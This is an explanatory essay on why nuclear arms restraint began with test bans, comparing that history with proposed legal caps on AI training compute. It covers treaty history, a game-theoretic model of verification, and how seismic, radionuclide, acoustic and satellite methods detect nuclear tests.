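# Why nuclear restraint began with limits on testing, and whether limits on AI training could follow the same path

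## Nuclear tests, stockpiles and AI training runs

A nuclear test is the explosion of a nuclear device to learn whether, and how well, a design works. On 5 August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which bans such explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground. *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* (Kimball and Boese, 2003) describes it as the first agreement negotiated to regulate the nuclear competition between Washington and Moscow. The two governments did not accept any cap on the missiles that carry their warheads until nine years later, and no treaty has limited weapons research.

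Some people who worry about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) propose a legal limit on the computation that a developer may use to train one model. This limit seems to apply at a similar point in the technology's development to a limit on nuclear testing. How similar the two cases are depends on what each limit would stop.

### Four things a state can limit

Work on nuclear weapons has four parts, and a treaty can limit any of them: research, production of fissile material, explosive testing and the stockpile. Research covers calculation, computer simulation and laboratory experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. Fissile material is the plutonium or highly enriched uranium that can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb, and a state needs reactors or enrichment plants to produce it. The stockpile consists of the warheads and the missiles, submarines and aircraft that deliver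 them.

In the 1950s the two sides repeatedly tied these parts together. The Soviet Union first proposed a test ban in May 1955, as part of a disarmament plan that also called for closing all foreign military bases. President Dwight Eisenhower endorsed a ban in 1957, on the condition that fissile material production also stop and that international inspectors have access. According to Kimball and Boese, neither package had any chance of being accepted by the other side. The 1963 treaty covered only testing, and it did not ban underground tests, which both countries continued for nearly three more decades.

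### What a designer learns from a test

A fission bomb gets its energy from splitting heavy atoms. When a neutron splits a nucleus of uranium-235 or plutonium-239, the nucleus releases two or three more neutrons, which can split others. In an implosion design, conventional explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until it is supercritical, meaning that each split causes, on average, more than one further split. The core then has roughly a millionth of a second before its own heat blows it apart. The bomb's yield, the energy the explosion releases, depends on how many atoms split in that time. Engineers measure yield in kilotons, or thousands of tons of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb released about 15 kilotons.

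A thermonuclear weapon, or hydrogen bomb, needs a fission bomb to set it off. X-rays from the fission bomb compress and heat a separate stage of fusion fuel. Light nuclei in the fuel then join, releasing energy and neutrons that split more uranium. Thermonuclear weapons release far more energy for their weight than pure fission bombs, which suits them to missiles, and their yields can reach megatons (thousands of kilotons). In an intermediate design, the boosted fission weapon, a little fusion gas inside the core supplies extra neutrons.

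So much happens so quickly in a nuclear explosion that calculations of its yield can be badly wrong. The designers of the American Castle Bravo device expected about 6 megatons in 1954 and got 15, because they had misjudged how one form of lithium in the fuel would behave. Twenty years later, Soviet negotiators raised the concern that such uncertainty could lead a country to break the treaty by accident, since a weapon predicted to yield 145 kilotons might exceed the limit of 150. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nuclear Weapon Test Bans* (2017), the American and Soviet governments agreed that one or two accidental breaches a year would not count as violations, though the other government could investigate them.

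How much a designer learns depends on the size of the explosion. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, draws on a 2012 report by the US National Academies of Sciences to set out the steps:

- An experiment barely past the supercritical threshold helps with safety questions, with checking design software and with confirming some simple fission designs.
- Anything under 100 tons is useful for safety tests and for developing low-yield, unboosted fission devices.
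- Between 100 tons and 1 kiloton, a state can pursue improved implosion designs and prove that a compact weapon works.

None of this amounts to a full test of a thermonuclear weapon. The historian Richard Rhodes, in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Limited or Partial Test Ban Treaty (LTBT/PTBT)* (2016), judges that without tests a newcomer would find it "difficult if not impossible" to develop the high-yield weapons that ballistic missiles require.

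The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, which its negotiators took to mean any self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction, whether for weapons or for peaceful purposes. Subcritical experiments, in which explosives shock plutonium without starting such a reaction, are still allowed, as TWZ's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges* points out, so a government can comply with the treaty and still run a weapons laboratory.

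### The agreements so far

The table lists the main agreements by year of signature. All those on arsenals were between Washington and Moscow alone.

| Signed | On testing | On arsenals |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 | Partial Test Ban Treaty: no tests in the atmosphere, in outer space or under water. In force since October 1963 | |
| 1972 | | SALT I: a five-year freeze on launchers for long-range ballistic missiles |
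| 1974 | Threshold Test Ban Treaty: no US or Soviet weapon test above 150 kilotons. In force only from December 1990 | |
| 1976 | Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty: the same 150-kiloton limit for non-military explosions. In force only from 1990 | |
| 1979 | | SALT II: equal ceilings on missile launchers and bombers. Never in force |
| 1987 | | INF Treaty: no ground-launched missiles of intermediate range. The United States withdrew in 2019 |
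| 1991 | | START I: large cuts in long-range weapons. Expired in 2009 |
| 1996 | Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty: no nuclear explosions anywhere. Not in force | |
| 2002 | | Moscow Treaty: at most 2,200 deployed strategic warheads each |
| 2010 | | New START: at most 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each. Expired on 5 February 2026 |

For decades, governments have discussed a treaty to end the production of fissile material for weapons, but they have never concluded one.

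The 1963 treaty has also lasted longer than every arsenal agreement in the table. After New START lapsed, no formal limits remained on the American and Russian strategic arsenals, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility*. The presidents of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement set no timeline and did not mention a possible arms-reduction agreement, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge*.

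### Where testing stands in late 2026

Most states treat the comprehensive ban as binding in practice, although it lacks full legal force. It has 188 signatures and 179 ratifications, but it cannot take effect until 44 named states have all ratified it, and nine of them are missing. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists the nine: the United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed without ratifying, India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. Testing has nevertheless become rare. States have set off more than 2,000 nuclear explosions since 1945, but fewer than twelve in the past three decades. The United States last tested in 1992, and China's last acknowledged test was in 1996.

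On 30 October 2025, President Donald Trump announced that the United States would start testing its nuclear weapons again "on an equal basis" with other countries. It was unclear what he had ordered. Some listeners feared a return to nuclear explosions, while others thought he meant missile tests. He had addressed the Department of War, but Lewis and Stein (2025) observed in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests nuclear weapons, and that it does so all the time and in many ways.

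Three months later, Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, gave an official explanation. DiNanno (2026), in *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*, said the president had been referring to Russian and Chinese tests that break those countries' own moratoria. He accused Russia of supercritical tests and China of a nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020, which he said China had muffled to escape detection. His explanation suggests that the president meant small nuclear explosions rather than missile flights, though DiNanno announced no test and gave no date for one.

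China called the charge groundless and a pretext for American testing. The public evidence does not settle the matter. Liang reports that the treaty organisation's monitoring network picked up two seismic events that day, both far below the size at which it can reliably detect a nuclear test, and that Norwegian seismologists could neither confirm nor refute the allegation. In October 2026, the Arms Control Association's director, Daryl Kimball, wrote in *The CTBT at 30* that the American accusations still lacked independent confirmation.

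No announced or confirmed nuclear explosion has followed Trump's statement. An underground blast in Nevada on 30 September 2026 used chemical explosives and was meant to improve detection of other countries' hidden tests, according to the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American warheads (NNSA, 2026). In November the Russian daily Kommersant's *Глава ПК ОДВЗЯИ предупредил об «эффекте домино» в случае новых ядерных испытаний* still gave North Korea's 2017 test as the world's most recent. It also repeated Moscow's warning that Russia would test if the United States did. The moratorium therefore survives, but three of the largest nuclear powers openly dispute whether all of them are keeping it.

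### Training runs, FLOP and inference

The AI models discussed here, such as the language models behind chatbots, are very large mathematical functions. Their behaviour depends on parameters, which are numbers that start out more or less random. A training run is the computation that sets these parameters using data or practice on tasks. In the main phase, the model receives text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the next token. The training software compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. This process repeats over trillions of tokens. Developers usually add later phases in which the model attempts problems and the software reinforces the attempts that succeed.

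Inference is running the trained model to produce answers or actions. Every question a user types into a chatbot triggers some inference, which need not change the model's parameters.

Developers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. (FLOP per second is a different quantity, the speed of a chip.) A common estimate for language models is:

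FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six comes from counting operations. To process one token, the computer performs about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, which makes two FLOP. Working out how each parameter contributed to the error takes about twice as much again, so another four. Many large models send each token through only some of their parameters, and in that case only the active ones count. A model with 10^12 (a trillion) active parameters and 2×10^13 (twenty trillion) training tokens thus needs about

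6 × 10^12 × 2×10^13 = 1.2×10^26 FLOP.

If a developer had 50,000 chips that each sustained 4×10^14 FLOP per second, the run would take about 70 days. Inference needs only the first two of the six operations, so the model uses about 2×10^12 FLOP for each token it generates. It could generate 60 trillion tokens before inference used as much computation as training.

The estimate is good enough for comparing runs but rougher than it looks as a basis for law. It leaves out failed runs and preliminary experiments. It also fits the practice phases poorly, because the model has to write out its attempts before it can learn from them, and a regulator would have to decide whether that writing counts as training. A training cap, a legal limit on the FLOP that may go into one model, would need rules for these cases.

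It would also need a fixed number, like the 150-kiloton limit signed in 1974, which still meant the same thing in 1990. The industry term "frontier model" does not provide one, because it refers to the most capable models at a given moment and those close behind them. As developers build better models, older ones drop out of the category without having changed.

The four parts of nuclear weapons work have rough counterparts in AI. Weapons research corresponds to AI research, fissile material to advanced chips as the scarce physical input, nuclear tests to training runs, and the stockpile to trained models running inference. The whole comparison depends on the pairing of tests with training runs, which is also the one that fits least well. A nuclear test destroys the device and leaves its designers with knowledge, while a training run leaves its developer with the finished product, a file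 of parameters that anyone who holds it can copy.

In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom, which agreed on little else, limited nuclear testing but not research, fissile material or stockpiles. Why did they start with tests, and do their reasons also apply to AI training runs?

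## When rivals can agree to limit arms

A limit on arms is tractable if both sides can accept it and each can check that the other is keeping it. It is effective if it changes what they build. The 1963 test ban was clearly tractable, but its effectiveness is debatable because the United States and the Soviet Union moved their tests underground and kept designing new warheads.

People also disagree about what a limit should achieve. In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, Maurer (2018) traces the disagreement to rival theories of why wars start. People who blame arms manufacturers and military establishments want disarmament, which shrinks both the arsenals and the institutions behind them. Those who blame weapons that reward whoever strikes first want stability, which means limiting those weapons but not the ones that strengthen deterrence. Those who blame aggressive states want advantage, which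 means limits that hold such states back and keep peaceful ones ahead. Maurer finds the historical record too mixed to show who is right.

Factions within one government can back the same treaty for different reasons. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited each superpower to two sites for shooting down incoming missiles. State Department officials wanted a low limit because they thought missile defences would upset the nuclear balance. The defense secretary, Melvin Laird, had wanted a dozen American sites to exploit a lead in the technology. Once it was clear that Congress would probably pay for only two, he began to favour a treaty that would hold the Soviets to the same number. The treaty banned testing "exotic" new defences but not researching them, so Laird and his allies could hope to deploy something better later.

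### How much checking a deal needs

Arms races are expensive, and two rivals could often keep the same balance of power more cheaply by agreeing not to run one. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that rivals seldom agree because of a transparency–security trade-off, in which the access that proves a state is complying can also expose its military weaknesses. They find the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat, incomplete because a state can prove its compliance by letting inspectors in.

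Their model has two states, A and B. B is tempted to arm, and A can respond by attacking, imposing sanctions or building up its own forces. Under a deal, B refrains from arming and A gives B better terms in their other disputes. In each period B can cheat by trying to arm in secret. The deal ends if A catches B cheating, or if B succeeds and the new weapons become known.

The simplest case is a deal without inspections, in which A relies on spies and on national technical means, its own satellites and sensors. Such a deal is possible if and only if

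δ[λ + τ(1−λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W−V)

where:

- δ is how much a payoff next period counts compared with the same payoff now;
- λ is the chance that one period of secret arming succeeds;
- τ is the chance that A detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded;
- S is the surplus from the deal, or what the two states gain between them by avoiding the costs of arming and conflict;
- k is what one period of arming costs B;
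- W is what B can expect once it has the new weapons, and V is what it can expect if the deal collapses.

The right-hand side is B's temptation to cheat, which is the likely gain minus the cost of trying. The left-hand side is what B risks by cheating. S is the most A can offer as a reward for compliance, and B loses it either by succeeding (λ) or by failing and getting caught (τ(1−λ)).

As an invented example, suppose that δ = 0.95, λ = 0.1, k = 0.3, S = 2 and W−V = 10. The temptation is −0.3 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.65. The expected loss is 0.95 × (0.1 + 0.9τ) × 2, or 0.19 + 1.71τ. For the loss to outweigh the temptation, τ, A's chance of catching B in each period, must be at least 0.46/1.71, or about 27 per cent. Cheating would then not be worthwhile for B, even though it would get its weapons before A noticed about three times in ten if it kept trying.

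The required τ is very sensitive to speed. If λ rises to 0.2, so that B's secret programme is twice as likely to succeed in any period, τ must reach 0.80. At λ = 0.25, even certain detection is not enough, because B is too likely to finish before A can react. Coe and Vaynman set such cases aside by assuming that periods are short and that B can do only a little in each. That assumption is reasonable for battleships but less obviously so for a technology in which a rival could gain a decisive lead in weeks.

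If A's own monitoring is too weak, B can raise τ by admitting inspectors. B must be open enough for A to catch cheating, but not so open that A would rather use what it learns to attack or outbuild B. If no level of openness meets both requirements, no deal is possible. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspectors would learn nothing militarily useful beyond whether B is complying, some deal always exists, however tempting it is to cheat. Their online appendix extends the model to two states that can both arm. A deal is then harder to reach because the same surplus must outweigh both states' temptations to cheat.

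### Warships, Iraq and the Cold War

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on rivalries that, by their estimate, account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over the past two centuries.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited their large warships but not their armies or air forces. The Washington and London naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 capped the size, total tonnage and guns of these ships but did not provide for inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, where spies and journalists could see it. The British Admiralty accepted that it would miss small breaches of the tonnage rules, because it expected to notice any large one.

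Aircraft and soldiers were harder to count than warships. A civilian aircraft factory could switch to bombers, and a country with conscription could expand its army quickly. Inspectors could have watched for this, as Allied inspectors had in defeated Germany. But British officials refused inspections because they did not want anyone, especially France, to see how low their stocks of war material had fallen. France was relying on a British promise to help defend it against Germany. The naval treaties held down spending on large warships for more than a decade, but other kinds of arming continued.

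In Iraq, inspectors might have exposed secrets about Saddam Hussein's own safety. By 1996 Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at presidential palaces and at the Special Security Office, which was responsible both for hiding weapons work and for guarding Saddam. The United States was trying to have him overthrown at the time, and the CIA had infiltrated inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off there would have been no war. That goes further than their evidence, because it assumes that Washington cared more about removing the weapons than about removing Saddam.

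American officials recognised the trade-off early in the Cold War. In a 1951 estimate, the CIA warned that more thorough inspections would make Soviet concealment harder but put more American secrets at risk. The same issue came up in the test-ban talks, as Coe and Vaynman document in their appendix. American and British negotiators wanted to inspect the sites of suspicious tremors because seismometers could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. The Soviet side replied that compulsory inspections would amount to espionage. In 1959, however, Moscow accepted inspections in Antarctica, where they did not threaten its military secrets.

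In 1964 the United States proposed to freeze both sides' numbers of missiles, bombers and missile defences, with extensive inspections. The Soviet Union refused the inspections, and American officials privately doubted that the United States could accept them either. In 1972 the SALT I agreement froze the number of missile launchers without inspections. Negotiators limited launchers because satellites could by then detect them, but not the missiles themselves. Coe and Vaynman credit the satellites with making the deal possible. However, satellites may not be the whole explanation, because the Soviet Union had fewer weapons in 1964 and a freeze would have kept it behind.

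Satellites alone could not verify the INF Treaty of 1987, because the intermediate-range missiles it covered travelled on launchers that could move at night. In the early 1980s Washington demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then decided that it could not risk them at home. It later proposed giving inspectors access to one missile factory, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (Vaynman 2021) calls this kind of arrangement "demonstrable control", meaning that the inspected side can restrict what an instrument collects and confirm that it collects nothing more. Without such control, a more powerful sensor may make an agreement less likely.

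### Technologies with civilian uses

Nearly every weapon has some civilian counterpart, but the overlap is much greater for some technologies than for others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes this overlap with two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use. It depends on what the equipment looks like, how it is developed, where it is deployed and how quickly it could be converted. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology.

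Inspectors need more access when distinguishability is low, but that access will reveal too much about a country's other capabilities if integration is high. An inspector at a nuclear power programme learns little about a country's conventional forces, while one at a drone factory may learn how to defeat or copy many other products. Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 military technologies by these two properties, and some changed category over time.

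| | Narrow range of uses | Wide range of uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell military from civilian | Few obstacles to a deal. Example: long-range missiles since 1970 | Inspections expose too much, but states can often do without them. Example: warships |
| Hard to tell military from civilian | States need inspections and can usually bear them. Example: nuclear fuel plants | States need inspections but cannot bear them. Examples: drones, cyber weapons, satellites since 1970 |

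Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right-hand corner the "dead zone". The only agreement in it is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no adequate verification system. The Soviet Union joined the convention but still ran an enormous biological weapons programme.

Long-range missiles moved into a category that is easier to limit when governments began putting them in underground silos, while civilian space rockets still stood on open launch pads. Vaynman and Volpe give this change much of the credit for SALT I and say that better satellites had little to do with the agreement. In an earlier paper, Vaynman and Coe credited the satellites. The two explanations are compatible, because the difference between silos and launch pads helps only a government that can see both.

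Vaynman and Volpe expect artificial intelligence to fall into the dead zone. An outsider would have to examine the inner workings of an AI system to learn whether it was military, and governments would fear that such access could expose many other military systems and commercial products. They suggest that governments may do better to limit how they use AI than to limit the capability itself. Their forecast about AI is an extrapolation, because their data cover weapons and the vehicles that carry them but leave out components such as microprocessors.

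It also concerns limits on military AI, whereas a training cap could apply to every run above a certain size, whoever ordered it. Inspectors would not need to tell military runs from civilian ones. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar possibility for the interwar years: a ban on making any mechanised vehicles, civilian or military, would have been easier to check but might have done too much harm to the civilian economy. A general training cap would also be easier to check, and it might also do too much economic harm. It would not remove the risk from integration, since anyone inspecting a data centre might learn much more than the size of a run.

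### The case for politics

A rival explanation is that politics mattered more than the thing being limited. In October 1962 the Cuban missile crisis brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. Ten months later they signed the test ban. On this view, President John F. Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wanted an agreement after the crisis, and talks on testing happened to be well advanced already. Institutions may also have helped. James Goodby, who worked at the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency during the negotiations, stresses in an essay for the Hoover Institution what a small agency with direct access to the president could do.

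In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman (2026) argues that domestic uncertainty, such as a change of leader or social unrest, can make arms control possible. Rivals that had relied on informal understandings may hedge by signing an agreement with little monitoring. Those that expect deception may take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive verification. The 1963 treaty looks somewhat like a hedge because it followed an informal moratorium and has no inspections. But neither superpower changed its leader between the Cuban crisis and the signing, so Vaynman's explanation would apply only if there was another source of domestic uncertainty.

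Coe and Vaynman answer explanations based on domestic politics by arguing that American hawks and doves disagreed mainly about how likely Soviet cheating was and how much it would matter. If inspections had carried no security risk, both governments could have accepted as many as the most suspicious faction wanted. The argument helps explain why the quarrels were so hard to settle, but it also makes the theory hard to refute, because almost any dispute over a treaty can be redescribed as a dispute over cheating.

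The INF Treaty, the longest case study in Vaynman's book, shows how hard it can be to separate the two explanations. In the mid-1980s, soon after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power, Soviet political leaders came to accept inspections after deciding that their generals were hiding waste and incompetence more than military secrets. The new American proposal was less intrusive, but the Soviet leadership had also changed its mind about what inspectors could safely see.

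Comparing the same activity under different political conditions helps separate the explanations. Governments could already detect atmospheric tests from abroad in 1958. In March of that year the Soviet Union offered to stop testing if the United States and Britain did the same, and the resulting moratorium lasted nearly three years, according to CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023). Restraint on testing therefore did not require a crisis like the one over Cuba in 1962. But the moratorium collapsed in 1961, partly because of doubts about verification and partly because of domestic pressure to resume testing. The visibility of atmospheric tests had changed little by 1963, so it cannot explain why the two sides reached a treaty then and not earlier.

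Different weapons can also be compared under similar political conditions. In 1963, during the same thaw in relations, the same governments banned tests in the atmosphere but left out underground tests, for which they could not agree on inspections. The proposed missile freeze failed the following year. In June 1979, months before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan damaged relations, the superpowers signed SALT II, which limited missiles, while their talks on anti-satellite weapons were stalling. Soviet negotiators wanted to count the American Space Shuttle as an anti-satellite weapon, and the Americans struggled to find a way to prove that it was not one.

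These comparisons suggest that politics largely determines when rivals reach an agreement, and the nature of the weapon determines what the agreement can cover. New START lapsed even though satellites can still count missile silos, which fits this pattern.

The best further evidence would be records of why the negotiators left underground tests out of the 1963 treaty. If leaders on both sides privately wanted to keep testing underground, the argument about inspections was partly a pretext, and the treaty's scope reflects what their weapons designers were willing to give up. Public negotiating positions cannot settle this. Coe and Vaynman report that American officials sometimes proposed inspections they would not have accepted themselves, because they were confident the Soviets would refuse. Records of internal Soviet discussions would show how sincere those refusals were, but they are much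 harder to obtain.

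## How a nuclear explosion is detected from a distance

American and British negotiators wanted inspections because they could not settle every suspicious case with instruments outside the Soviet Union. Settling a case takes detection, identification and attribution. Detection means noticing that something has happened, and roughly when and where. Identification means showing that it was a nuclear explosion rather than something like an earthquake, a mining blast or a meteor. Attribution means working out which state was responsible.

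An instrument can be good at one of these tasks and poor at another. A seismometer can detect an underground test on the far side of the world, but it cannot prove that the explosion was nuclear, because chemical explosives shake the ground in much the same way. Fresh fission products on an air filter do prove it, but they may not show where the explosion happened, because the wind can carry them thousands of kilometres. In September 1949 an American aircraft collected such debris over the North Pacific, which revealed that the Soviet Union had tested its first bomb a few days earlier. The United States could easily attribute the test because no other rival could have built a bomb by then.

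### Seismic waves

An underground explosion sends several kinds of wave through the earth. P waves travel fastest, squeezing and stretching the rock along their path as sound does to air. S waves are slower and shake the rock from side to side. Surface waves travel along the top of the crust and arrive last.

An explosion pushes the surrounding rock outward in all directions within a fraction of a second. This compresses the rock but hardly shears it, so explosions often produce strong, abrupt and fairly simple P waves, according to the National Academies' *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997). In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other along a fault, and this shearing produces strong S waves. The sliding also takes longer and involves a larger area than an explosion, so more of the energy goes into long, slow surface waves.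 Even an explosion makes some S waves, because real rock is cracked, layered and already under stress.

For larger events, seismologists tell explosions from earthquakes by comparing two magnitudes. They measure body-wave magnitude (mb) from P waves with a period of about one second, and surface-wave magnitude (Ms) from surface waves with a period of about 20 seconds. Each extra unit of magnitude means waves ten times as large. When an explosion and an earthquake have the same mb, the explosion's Ms is typically about one unit lower.

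Small events produce surface waves too weak to measure at a distance, so seismologists compare the strength of the P and S waves at closer stations. A high P/S ratio points to an explosion. But some rocks absorb S waves more than others, so a ratio is of little use until analysts have compared it with the ratios from known earthquakes and explosions in the same area. Depth also helps distinguish the two, since many earthquakes start far deeper than anyone can drill.

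These methods work well when the signal is strong and there are good records of past events. On 27 February 2022, stations recorded a seismic event of body-wave magnitude (mb) 4.8 close to Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site. *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor Earthquake* (Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk, 2022) found that the event's waves looked more like those of earlier earthquakes in the region than those of China's past tests.

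### From magnitude to yield

For explosions in hard rock at the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, seismologists have estimated that

mb = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀(Y)

where Y is the yield in kilotons. This gives:

- for 1 kiloton, 4.45 + 0.75 × 0 = 4.45
- for 10 kilotons, 4.45 + 0.75 × 1 = 5.20
- for 100 kilotons, 4.45 + 0.75 × 2 = 5.95

At 150 kilotons, the limit in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, the formula gives a seismic magnitude of 6.08. The National Academies put the largest Soviet tests under that treaty at about 6.1.

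Estimating yield from magnitude is less certain. An error of 0.3 in magnitude changes the estimated yield by a factor of 2.5. Geology can cause an even larger error. At the American test site in Nevada, where the rock absorbs more of the energy, the corresponding formula is mb = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀(Y). An analyst who applied it to a legal 150-kiloton test at Semipalatinsk would have estimated about 470 kilotons and accused the Soviet Union of a gross violation. American officials did make such accusations, which many seismologists blamed on the geology. *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), from the German foreign-policy institute SWP, cites allegations of cheating as one reason the 1974 treaty did not enter into force until 1990.

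### Radioactive particles and gases

Fission leaves behind dozens of radioactive isotopes that are rare or absent in nature. After an atmospheric test, they condense onto dust, which pumps on the ground or in aircraft can draw through filters. Analysts can also learn about the bomb from the mixture of isotopes. Debris from China's first test, in 1964, showed American analysts that the bomb had used uranium rather than the plutonium they had expected.

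After an underground test, the rock traps most of the solid particles. Xenon gas hardly reacts with anything, so some of it may seep out through cracks. Four of its radioactive isotopes, which decay at different rates, are useful for monitoring. Nuclear reactors and factories that make medical isotopes release these isotopes too, but usually in different proportions. Analysts measure the proportions and run weather models backwards to see where the gas could have come from.

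Radioactive xenon can show that an explosion detected by seismic waves was nuclear, but the gas may stay trapped underground, and it decays quickly. The most useful isotope, xenon-133, loses half its radioactivity about every five days, so only about 2 per cent remains after a month.

### Sound and light

At a certain depth in the ocean, temperature and pressure form a channel that bends sound waves back towards its centre. Sound in this channel can cross an ocean basin with little loss, so a handful of underwater microphones can cover most of the world's seas. An underwater explosion leaves a gas bubble that repeatedly expands and collapses, producing a regular series of pulses that an earthquake does not produce.

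A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere generates infrasound, which is sound too low-pitched for people to hear and can travel thousands of kilometres. Volcanoes, large mining blasts and meteors also generate infrasound that can travel this far. In 2013 a meteor exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk with the energy of several hundred kilotons of TNT, and infrasound stations around the world recorded it.

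Satellites can detect a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere by its double flash, a pattern that almost nothing in nature produces at such brightness. The fireball first shines brightly, but within milliseconds the shock wave heats the air in front of it until that air is opaque. The opaque air hides the hotter gas inside, and the light dims. As the shock wave expands and cools, the air becomes transparent again and the fireball shines through for a second, longer flash. The time between the flashes is longer for larger explosions, so analysts can use it to estimate the yield.

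To test in secret, a state would have to keep all of these signals low at once, as the National Academy of Sciences' *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002) points out.

### The International Monitoring System

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty created the CTBTO, an organisation in Vienna that runs a worldwide network called the International Monitoring System. The treaty provides for 337 facilities in the network.

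| Type | Number | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic stations | 50 | Detecting underground explosions |
| Auxiliary seismic stations | 120 | Locating and measuring events that other stations have detected |
| Hydroacoustic stations | 11 | Detecting explosions under water |
| Infrasound stations | 60 | Detecting explosions in the atmosphere |
| Radionuclide stations | 80, half of them equipped for xenon | Confirming that an explosion was nuclear |
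| Radionuclide laboratories | 16 | Checking samples from the stations |

By February 2026 the organisation had certified 307 of them, according to its executive secretary, Floyd (2026). The network has no satellites to look for flashes, but the United States does, and it is free to use their data to judge whether other countries are complying.

*An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) describes how the seismic part works. Many stations are arrays of sensors spread over several kilometres. Adding the sensors' recordings together strengthens a real signal and cancels out much of the random noise, so an array of 16 sensors can in principle be four times as sensitive as one. The stations send their recordings continuously to the CTBTO's data centre. Software there compares the average ground motion at a station over a short window with the average over a longer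 one, and flags a signal when the ratio is high enough. Other software then looks for sets of signals that could have come from a single event, and analysts check the results.

The CTBTO's public claims about what the network can detect have varied. In October 2025, its Executive Secretary, Robert Floyd, said that the network "can and will detect any nuclear weapon test explosion anywhere on the planet" (Floyd, 2025, *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*). In February 2026, he said it could detect explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3 per cent of the Hiroshima bomb. That figure cannot hold equally everywhere. For a large area around Lop Nur, Kitov estimates that the network's event list is complete only down to about magnitude mb 4.0, which corresponds to an explosion of about 250 tons by the Semipalatinsk formula or about 1,300 tons by the Nevada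 formula.

Seismologists can do much better at well-studied sites. Around 2000, Norwegian seismologists watching Russia's Arctic test site on Novaya Zemlya could account for every event there of magnitude 2.5 or more since 1992. Seismologists can also compare new recordings with stored waveforms of earlier events at the same place, which can reveal signals that ordinary software misses. Liang cites an estimate by two experts at an American weapons laboratory that this method might reveal an underground explosion of a few tons or less at a known test site. But detecting a signal that small would not show what caused it.

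North Korea's six nuclear tests have been the network's only clear trials since the 1990s. The network's seismic stations detected all six, from the 2006 test, with a magnitude of about 4.1 and a yield below 1 kiloton, to the 2017 test, with a magnitude of about 6.1. Xenon detection was less reliable. A station in Canada detected traces about two weeks after the 2006 test, and one in Japan detected them 55 days after the February 2013 test. No station found xenon from the 2009 test, although it was larger than the 2006 test.

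The site still produces tremors that analysts must distinguish from new tests. Starr (2026) reports in *North Korea Stopped Nuclear Testing in 2017* that the testing there triggered nearly 1,400 earthquakes. The network can also help dispel rumours. In April 2026, Floyd rejected social media claims that two tremors in Iran in late 2024 had been secret tests, Rudaw reported.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) finds no known major failure in the network's record. That is encouraging but limited evidence. North Korea announced its tests and conducted them all at one site, and if the network had missed a hidden test elsewhere, outsiders might never have found out.

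### What governments could see in 1963

In 1963 governments had no such network, but the United States already had a good chance of detecting a nuclear test in the atmosphere. It had aircraft to collect debris, ground stations to record pressure waves, and receivers to pick up the radio pulse from a nuclear explosion. The debris could usually show whether the explosion was nuclear. Underwater tests could be detected in a similar way, from their sound and radioactivity.

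Space was harder to monitor than the atmosphere. The first two American satellites for detecting nuclear explosions, called Vela, went into orbit on 17 October 1963, a week after the Partial Test Ban Treaty entered into force. They carried detectors for X-rays, gamma rays and neutrons from explosions in space. Only later versions carried sensors for the double flash. Ease of detection therefore explains the ban on atmospheric tests better than the ban on tests in deep space, for which the negotiators were partly counting on instruments not yet in orbit.

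A large underground test would have been hard to miss, but a small one could have been mistaken for an earthquake. Seismologists had few sensitive stations near Soviet territory and little experience with underground tests. During the moratorium of 1958 to 1961, Kennedy's political and military advisers feared that the Soviet Union was still testing underground, according to the JFK Library. The United States could not rule this out with the instruments it had. The official list of Soviet tests that Russia published in 1996 includes none from that period, so the fear was probably unfounded.

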